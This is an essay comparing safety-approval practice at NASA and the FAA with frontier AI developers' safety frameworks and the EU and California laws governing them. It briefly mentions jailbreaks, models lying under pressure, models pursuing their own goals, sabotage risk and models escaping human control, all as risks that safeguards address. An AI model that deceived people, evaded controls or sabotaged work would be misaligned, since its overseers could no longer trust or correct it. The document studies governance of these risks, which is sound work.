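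The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, still the head of safety, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because some foam on the tank still needed a redesign. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station, so the main risk was to the vehicle. He also wanted to avoid a rush of flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision, and the shuttle returned safely.

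The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as the earlier flights with burnt rings didn't show that the seals were sound. In 1986 the engineers' objection never reached the people in charge of the launch. Twenty years later, because of the reform, the administrator knew who objected and why, and had to accept the risk under his own name. The authority could make NASA's leaders confront an objection, but it couldn't stop the launch. The same is true of safety groups at AI companies that only advise the chief executive.

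### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 for a planned stay of one to two weeks. Several thrusters failed during the approach, as some had on an uncrewed test flight in 2022. According to CGTN (2026), NASA reviewed the data, ran ground tests and brought the capsule back empty after 93 days. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

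An independent team later found hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Qualification tests whether hardware works in the conditions it will meet, so the gaps were failures of verification. Investigators also blamed NASA's leadership and culture, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it," said the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, when NASA released the findings.

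Having a technical authority evidently did not prevent NASA from approving a crewed flight on incomplete evidence. NASA did refuse to let the crew return in the capsule, even though Boeing maintained that it was safe. That refusal was probably easier because the crew had another way home. NASA took until February 2026, about 20 months after the launch, to classify the flight as a type A mishap, its most serious category and the one it had used for Challenger and Columbia.

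### The 737 MAX and a function that grew

An airliner's *certification basis* is the set of rules its design must meet. US manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settle it early, generally using the rules in force when the company applies, so that the requirements don't keep changing while engineers work. A company that modifies an existing model can often keep older rules for the parts it doesn't change. It can also ask for an exception if meeting a newer rule would be impractical. In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of a 1960s aircraft. The FAA agreed that the MAX did not need the full modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency.

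The MAX had larger engines, set further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing assessed the hazards of an early version of MCAS and then, in 2016, extended the function to work at low speeds.

| | Early version | Version that entered service |
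|---|---|---|
| When it acted | High-speed manoeuvres | Low-speed flight as well |
| What triggered it | An angle-of-attack sensor and a measure of g-force | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Most it could move the stabiliser at a time | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The new version of MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers said they did not. False readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

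The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, called authorised representatives. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. At Boeing, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 of them. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it could hardly afford to duplicate, but it means that the person checking a safeguard depends on the company that wants approval.

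The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined the results in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One authorised representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation, but did not report them to the FAA (Business Jet Traveler). In an internal survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

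Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressure as the first of the report's five themes. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. That gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition.

Taking work back from Boeing would not have solved every problem, because the FAA made some of the decisions itself. FAA specialists had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the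 software was ready.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and a panel appointed by the transportation secretary had been much less critical of the certification system. In January 2020 that panel defended delegation and said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The panel had a point. The hazard assessment relied on the assumption that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. A newer certification basis with the same assumption could have let the same design through. Even so, the FAA's engineers should have been told what the final version of MCAS could do.

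### Congress lifts its own deadline

In December 2020 Congress tried to end the exception for crew alerts. Its new law barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing expected to certify the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before then, but fell behind schedule.

Boeing argued that a common cockpit was safer than two alerting systems in one family because pilots would switch between versions of the MAX. Its chief executive also said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Relatives of the crash victims and the union for American Airlines pilots opposed an extension. The union argued that modern alerts would reduce confusion when several systems failed at once.

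In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. In return, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to retrofit the MAX aircraft they already fly.

This was a fairly good waiver. Congress granted it in public, had no aircraft of its own to deliver, and secured improvements to hundreds of aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. But Boeing had already designed both models and taken orders for them, so Congress faced the pressure that Justice Douglas had described in the reactor case, where refusing approval would have wasted money already spent.

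### Refusals that left a record

Accident investigations often show where a safeguard failed and who allowed it. They can't show how often independent control works, because commissions don't investigate accidents that were prevented. Even a well-documented refusal to approve a flight seldom proves that the flight would have failed. But the few refusals on record show that regulators sometimes use their authority even when doing so is expensive.

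In May 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing's 777X begin the flight tests that count towards certification. It cited missing safety data and a test flight in which the nose had pitched without a command from the pilots. The FAA did not allow those tests to start until July 2024. This is a very clear case, though it came just after the MAX crashes, when approving another Boeing aircraft too early would have been especially embarrassing.

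Public attention can also stop a waiver before the regulator decides. Boeing asked the FAA in 2023 for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7, whose engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine's housing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. Senators objected to the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request later that month.

In December 2020 SpaceX asked the FAA to waive its limit on public risk for a test of the Starship rocket. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket exploded on landing without hurting anyone. The FAA required an investigation and delayed the next test until it approved SpaceX's corrective measures. If SpaceX had accepted the refusal and waited for conditions that met the limit, few people outside the company and the FAA would have heard about the refusal.

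## What AI developers' frameworks and the law require

NASA's engineers could record an objection to a shuttle flight, but the administrator could overrule them. Similarly, each of the largest AI developers writes its own frontier safety framework, applies it to its own models and can change it. Europe and California now attach legal duties to these frameworks, but neither specifies which safeguards a model must have.

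### Who decides at each stage

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The OpenAI column is the most likely to change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

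| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safeguard standard? | The company, which also publishes stricter recommendations that don't bind it | The company gives guidelines and sets pass marks for each release | The company recommends security levels and may choose other safeguards once a model reaches a threshold |
| Who classifies the model? | Internal experts, subject to approval by two executives | An internal advisory group | The company, with outside experts as needed |
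| Who verifies the safeguards? | Internal experts, and outside reviewers in some cases | The same advisory group, sometimes with outside evidence | The company, subject to review by an unnamed "governance function" |
| Who approves release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The unnamed governance function |
| Who revises the rules? | The same two executives propose changes and the board approves them | The advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The company, subject to review by unnamed corporate bodies |

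None of the three gives an outsider a routine vote on whether to release a model.

At Anthropic, one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it and, with the chief executive, approves both the risk assessment and the release that relies on it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. The trust can elect directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But for an ordinary release, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

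Anthropic's internal review of its risk assessments has become less formal. Under the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each assessment. Under the July version, the company commits only to asking for internal feedback. It describes its April edits, which covered how it uses this feedback, as mostly clarifications. That may be right, but a reviewer whose job is to find faults will probably find more of them than a colleague who answers a request for comments.

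Criticism from Anthropic's external reviewers may also come after a model's release, because they receive the assessment up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic must commission an external review if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review, and since April it has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.

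The rule on external review also makes classification more important, because it applies only to models that cross the threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, and has reworded the definition twice since February because the threshold was hard to define precisely.

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the group judges, for example, that a misuse filter blocking 91% of attacks isn't good enough, it can ask for more tests, a better filter or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it, accept the remaining risk and release the model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

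A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This limits the chief executive's power, but the framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the board before acting. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not the advisory group's recommendation. If the chief executive overruled the group, people outside the company might never know, whereas NASA's administrator had to overrule his officials on the record.

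Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to assess. It allows a model to be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't say who sits on that body or whom they report to. The members could be executives who want the launch or people with no stake in it.

The company also has *alert thresholds*, test results that give early warning of a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the capability is still distant. Moving a threshold that gives its warning too early can be sensible, but the company making that judgment wants to release the model and has already seen its score.

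Smaller developers' policies often cover less. All 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered accountability and updates, but only eight had conditions for halting development. Seven covered *capability elicitation*, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. A company whose policy doesn't cover elicitation can run a weak test and still follow the policy.

### A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards

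In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI adopted both in April 2025 and credited Anthropic in a footnote.

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score the company has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go into the Capabilities Report, which the advisory group reads before deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs further study, such as laboratory tests by outside experts.

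The framework has two capability levels:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing danger. It needs adequate safeguards before release.
- **Critical** means that a model could create a new kind of danger. It needs adequate safeguards during development too. The first model OpenAI released at this level was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

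The Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and evidence of how well those protections work. It must also estimate the remaining risk and disclose any notable gaps in the evidence. For the invented company with the misuse filter, the first report would give the model's score on the biology test and explain how hard the testers had tried to raise it. The second would report that the filter blocked 910 of 1,000 attacks.

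OpenAI used to judge safeguards partly by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model may refuse every question in a standard test and still answer a prompt written to get around its safeguards, so it is better to test the safeguards directly.

Having two reports makes it harder to overlook a bad filter because of a reassuring capability score, or a worrying score because of a good filter. It can also save work, since OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards that it has already assessed. Much of a later model's safeguard verification may then be done before anyone is rushing to launch it. However, an old safeguard may suit the new model badly, as when a message filter is used on a coding agent. OpenAI therefore requires a new review when a change makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", and the advisory group settles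 doubtful cases.

But the same group reads both reports and recommends whether to release the model. The framework also lets staff choose each safeguard's pass mark while planning a particular release, possibly after they have seen the capability results. The two reports therefore create separate records and some separation in time, but almost no separation of authority.

The indicative thresholds are a weak form of precommitment. A score above the threshold doesn't settle the classification, because the advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. That discretion can favour safety. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. But OpenAI could also use the same discretion to classify a model as below the threshold, and then the stricter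 safeguards would not apply.

Anthropic has since dropped the pair. Its current policy requires one Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

A single report has an advantage because the danger depends on how a model and its safeguards work together. Anthropic must still state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards match its recommendations for the industry. But it must also explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, so the experts who draft the report assess the safeguards and make the case for release in the same document. I think this weakens the separation between the two, even if it gives readers a better picture of the overall risk.

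### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A strict developer can lose customers without making anyone much safer if attackers can use a rival's model instead. All three frameworks allow for this through *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what other models already pose.

OpenAI has the clearest escape clause. If it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it may lower its requirements. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

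OpenAI has another way to take rivals into account, with fewer conditions. Its advisory group routinely considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give this risk, or when considering it becomes an adjustment that OpenAI must announce. A company could probably avoid the announcement by treating a weaker filter as good enough in the circumstances.

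Google DeepMind's framework has no separate clause about rivals. When the company assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others use for similar models. It doesn't have to announce that a comparison with rivals affected a decision. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, its list of factors for judging safeguards leaves out rivals' models, though the security comparison still applies. Leaving them out makes sense, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for Google to lose control of its own model.

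Anthropic promised in its earlier policies to keep risk acceptable whatever other developers did. In its current policy, it promises to delay a model that could automate AI research until there is a strong case for its safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This makes competitors' progress a condition of the promise, whereas the usual escape clause makes it an exception. If competitors do have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are safe, it will delay its own until its safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

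The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the rewrite that gives its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But under those versions the company had to change a public rule before it could go ahead, and now it may be able to go ahead without breaking one.

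Anthropic has the strictest procedure for using a marginal-risk argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must also publish how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now.

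Comparisons like these can gradually weaken safeguards across the industry. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, with filters that block 95%, 90% and 70% of attacks. The first company lets its filter drop to 75%, which is still better than the third company's. The second notes that both rivals are now below it and lets its own filter drop to 75%. Each can argue that attackers already had an easier target. But some attackers would have tried only the product they knew, and if the third company later fixed its filter, the other two would have the weakest ones.

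OpenAI's conditions limit this process better than Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI must make a public statement and keep its safeguards above the rival's level after each reduction. None of the three texts requires a company to restore its old safeguards when its rival improves its own.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies with risk management in other high-risk industries. Its 65 criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Developers could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other, since a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

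Nearly all the companies shared three weaknesses: they didn't put a number on how much risk they would accept, specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The second finding is compatible with METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development, because a company can promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate without saying which capabilities would make it stop.

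Developers could object that the comparison is unfair because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody has comparable figures for attacks that use AI. This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of the risk, but a weaker reason to set no limit. A company can decide that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe is acceptable and a one-in-a-thousand chance isn't before it knows how to measure either. It would then at least have to explain why it thinks a model's risk is below the limit.

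A numerical limit can also be precise enough for anyone to check a result against it, yet still be lenient. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that allowed a model to be released if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The scores describe frameworks published by 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised theirs since. More importantly, the scores measure only what companies have written. Readers can learn from these documents that OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, or that the person who interprets Anthropic's policy also approves releases, but not how often the advisory group objects or whether anyone listens. A group without a veto could have more influence than a board that never uses its veto. Someone who read only NASA's rules before the Challenger accident would have wrongly concluded that senior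 managers knew about the damaged seals.

To find out whether separating the two approvals works in practice, outsiders would need to see dated recommendations, the decisions that followed and the reasons for any difference between them. OpenAI says it documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it should have such a record. Employees can ask for a summary, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to give the public one.

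### What the law adds

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks were a basis for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Companies can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

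Both separate the general framework, which explains how a company handles risk, from a report on each model.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| General framework | Goes in full to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The company must publish it and review it every year |
| Report on each model | Goes to the AI Office by the time of release, with short delays allowed in some cases | The company must publish it by the time of release |
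| After a change to the framework | The AI Office must get the new version within five business days | The company must publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's rules on frameworks apply to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, the largest fine for one violation is about 0.2% of revenue. California's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish its framework, doesn't follow it or makes a materially false statement about the risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

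SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require that framework to be strict. This gives companies a reason to be vague, like researchers who preregister a study of "health outcomes" without saying which ones. A template can help a company cover the required topics without settling the hard questions. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU code, that anyone may copy. A company could fill in its placeholder sections carefully or with a few noncommittal phrases.

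Under the EU code, the executive who monitors these risks must not also run research or product development. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. These are the closest rules in either text to separation in authority. But the company still decides whether to release the model, and it doesn't need the AI Office to approve the safeguards beforehand.

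Neither regime requires a company to get a regulator's agreement before relaxing its framework. Under California's SB 53, a company could lower a safeguard standard, release a model the next day and publish the new standard up to 30 days after the change. At Vogtle, by contrast, Southern Nuclear needed the NRC's agreement even to test a tank with a different gas. Anthropic's policy is stricter than SB 53 on timing, because the company promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

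A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the California and EU requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, which can be practical because the law and the company may define a catastrophe differently. OpenAI's legal document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

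But the split also leaves some of the strongest promises outside the document that a company must follow under SB 53. A regulator could still act if statements about those promises were false or misleading, but that is harder to prove than a failure to follow a written rule. OpenAI's legal framework gives little detail about who approves a release and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more. OpenAI could therefore weaken the advisory group in its rewrite without changing the legal document.

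## Anthropic's scaling policy in use, 2023 to 2026

A framework's text shows who may decide what, but only real releases test whether a company keeps to a standard written in advance. Anthropic has the longest record. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had replaced the policy at least eight times by July 2026, usually with a note explaining why.

### AI Safety Levels and the first year

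Anthropic built the early policy around *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level guards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

- **ASL-2** should stop most opportunistic attackers. Every Anthropic model was at this level until May 2025.
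- **ASL-3** should withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.
- **ASL-4** should protect the weights from states. Anthropic never defined it in full.

According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It changed the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. In one field it did not design its tests to show the safety margin the policy mentioned. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by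 step or taking the best of several answers.

The weak elicitation matters most of the four shortfalls because it can lead testers to underestimate a model. If a model answers each dangerous question correctly on 20% of attempts, a tester who asks each question once will record a score of about 20%, but someone who asks ten times and can recognise a right answer will get one about 89% of the time. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

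All four problems concerned classification, the stage that determines whether the expensive safeguards apply at all. Anthropic found and published the problems itself, so they aren't evidence of bad faith. It responded to the late tests by allowing six months between rounds instead of three, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. The reason is sensible, because a rushed test tends to understate what a model can do, but the company was still adding three months to a deadline it had missed by three days.

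In the same revision, version 2.0, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because, it said, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In return, it accepted a stricter default. It had to make a case that each model was well below every threshold, and if it couldn't, for instance because the tests were inconclusive, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

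### An amendment eight days before a release

Anthropic relied on that default on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch, the stronger safeguards would still not have been active.

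The standard for misuse was demanding but had no pass mark. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to specify how many hours the testers should spend, how much access they should have or what would count as failure. It argued that a sound pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly the company could spot and fix a successful attack. The same is true of the invented misuse filter, where closing accounts after a few blocked attempts would make 95% safer than it looks. But without a pass mark, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to judge whether the safeguards met the standard, and they also decided on the release.

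Anthropic changed the security standard itself eight days before the release, when version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. The amended footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The main text still listed employees among the thieves that ASL-3 should stop, but the footnote excluded those best placed to steal the weights.

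Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected at the time that the company had lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later gave an account that partly supports both sides. He recalled that some colleagues thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available, while others had always understood it to require less. He thought the company probably met the easier standard even without some of the special controls it had built.

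The amendment may have settled a real disagreement about what the standard meant, but it did so in favor of the lenient reading, at the moment when a strict one would have been hardest to meet. Nothing in the public record shows that Opus 4 would have failed the old wording, but nobody outside Anthropic can now check, because the company never had to report whether the model met it.

Anthropic could instead have used interim measures. Its policy let the two executives approve them if the full safeguards weren't ready, provided the measures gave the same assurance and the executives shared their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is close to a waiver, and it would have left the original requirement in place. It might not have helped if no quick measure could stop a determined insider. Still, if Anthropic had openly requested relief, it would have described the shortfall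 that the amendment removed from view.

Kydland and Prescott's old suggestion that new rules take effect only after a delay would have prevented this. With even a one-month delay, Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by the standard it had published before the model was ready.

### Could Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

In March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for models that do AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up progress in AI.

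At first Anthropic could easily rule out both by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By early 2026 models were passing most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior colleague's job. The staff knew the work better than outsiders, but their employer wanted to release the model.

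On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had less incentive than it seems to game this classification after locking the safeguards. Crossing the lower threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had for its most capable models, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own, but not a pause. When it launched the previous model, the company had also promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its decision, so it did much of the extra work without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

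Anthropic never had to apply the upper threshold, which would have tested the incentive better because crossing it required at least ASL-4 security.

### Version 3.0 and after

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, removed the lower threshold. It has only one threshold for automated research, which Anthropic reworded within six weeks.

| Policy | A model crosses the threshold if it could | Main consequence for Anthropic |
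|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment |
| 2.1 and 2.2, upper | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |
| 3.0 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Safety goals, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
| 3.1 | Replace all the company's research staff, or double the pace of progress | The same |

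The lowest level of research ability that triggers anything rose a long way, from replacing one junior researcher to doubling the pace of a whole field. The new threshold isn't necessarily wrong. If the old one had become impossible to judge, keeping it would likely have led to more surveys of staff.

The new threshold may be no easier to judge. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that growth in computing power, better algorithms and improvements after training had multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 4.2, 2.8 and 3 each year, or about 35 in total. Fitting two years of that growth into one would multiply the scale by 35², or roughly 1,200, which the company rounded to 1,000. Version 3.1 instead compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that rate once AI is doing much of the research. The company's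 worked example assumes yearly growth of 9, so a doubled pace means 9², or 81. The example is only an illustration, but the gap between 81 and 1,000 shows how much the threshold depends on the baseline.

Under version 3.1, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all the research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. This test is easier to picture, but judging whether a model meets it would probably mean asking the same staff again.

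Besides changing the threshold, version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by states moved into the second group, along with the requirement for a strong argument that very capable models would not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would still require that argument of itself if it had a clear lead.

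Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the promise. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research institute RAND considered the strongest security level currently unachievable without government help. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Easy definitions, like misclassifying a model, would have let the company satisfy its own rules without becoming safer, and it chose to drop the promise openly instead.

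Several promises remain binding whatever rivals do, including the ones on chemical and biological safeguards and on Risk Reports described in the previous section. Anthropic must also keep channels for staff to report breaches and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. The check does not assess whether following them made anyone safer.

The policy also introduced a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals on which the company grades itself. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one simply because it failed to reach it. By 2 April it had met two goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on data retention. These were probably not its hardest goals, since it met them within five weeks, though it replaced the first with more detailed ones.

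Later revisions were smaller. Version 3.1 also stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 29 April, version 3.2 added the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers over outside reviews. On 26 May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and changed how the company reports on individual models between Risk Reports. The July version kept the overall structure and included the looser internal review described in the previous section.

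### What Karnofsky saw from inside

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has described in detail how the old policy affected the company. Unusually, he helped invent this kind of policy, worked under one and then argued for loosening it. He is also married to Anthropic's president. His account is valuable, but it is also his case for a change he had been pushing for about a year.

His best evidence for setting standards in advance is Anthropic's defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritised better classifiers largely because ASL-3 called for them.

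Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies selling the models ran the same protections. These people had different bosses and priorities, and some doubted the danger. A public standard gave them a shared goal and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to attend their meetings. Karnofsky is less sure that this particular goal deserved so much effort.

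He also says that keeping a record helped. Once Anthropic had written down why it believed it met ASL-3, people who wanted to change a classifier or grant an exemption knew they would have to explain the decision in the next update. This discouraged riskier changes without banning them.

The results for security were mixed. Work towards ASL-3 brought more staff and a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy large files of weights. But Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Meeting one safety aim can set back another, as happened more seriously when engineers fitted an extra plate to the Fermi 1 reactor.

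He thinks the policy began to do harm at the higher levels. He saw no way to protect the weights from states within about two years except by stopping development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Nobody could plan towards that, so the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could also have badly damaged the company, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

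This is the most direct testimony available that a demanding safeguard standard puts pressure on classification, as the models of displacement predict. It is not evidence that anyone gamed the classification. People under such pressure may also be the least likely to notice its effect, like the participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, whose private judgements shifted along with their public ones.

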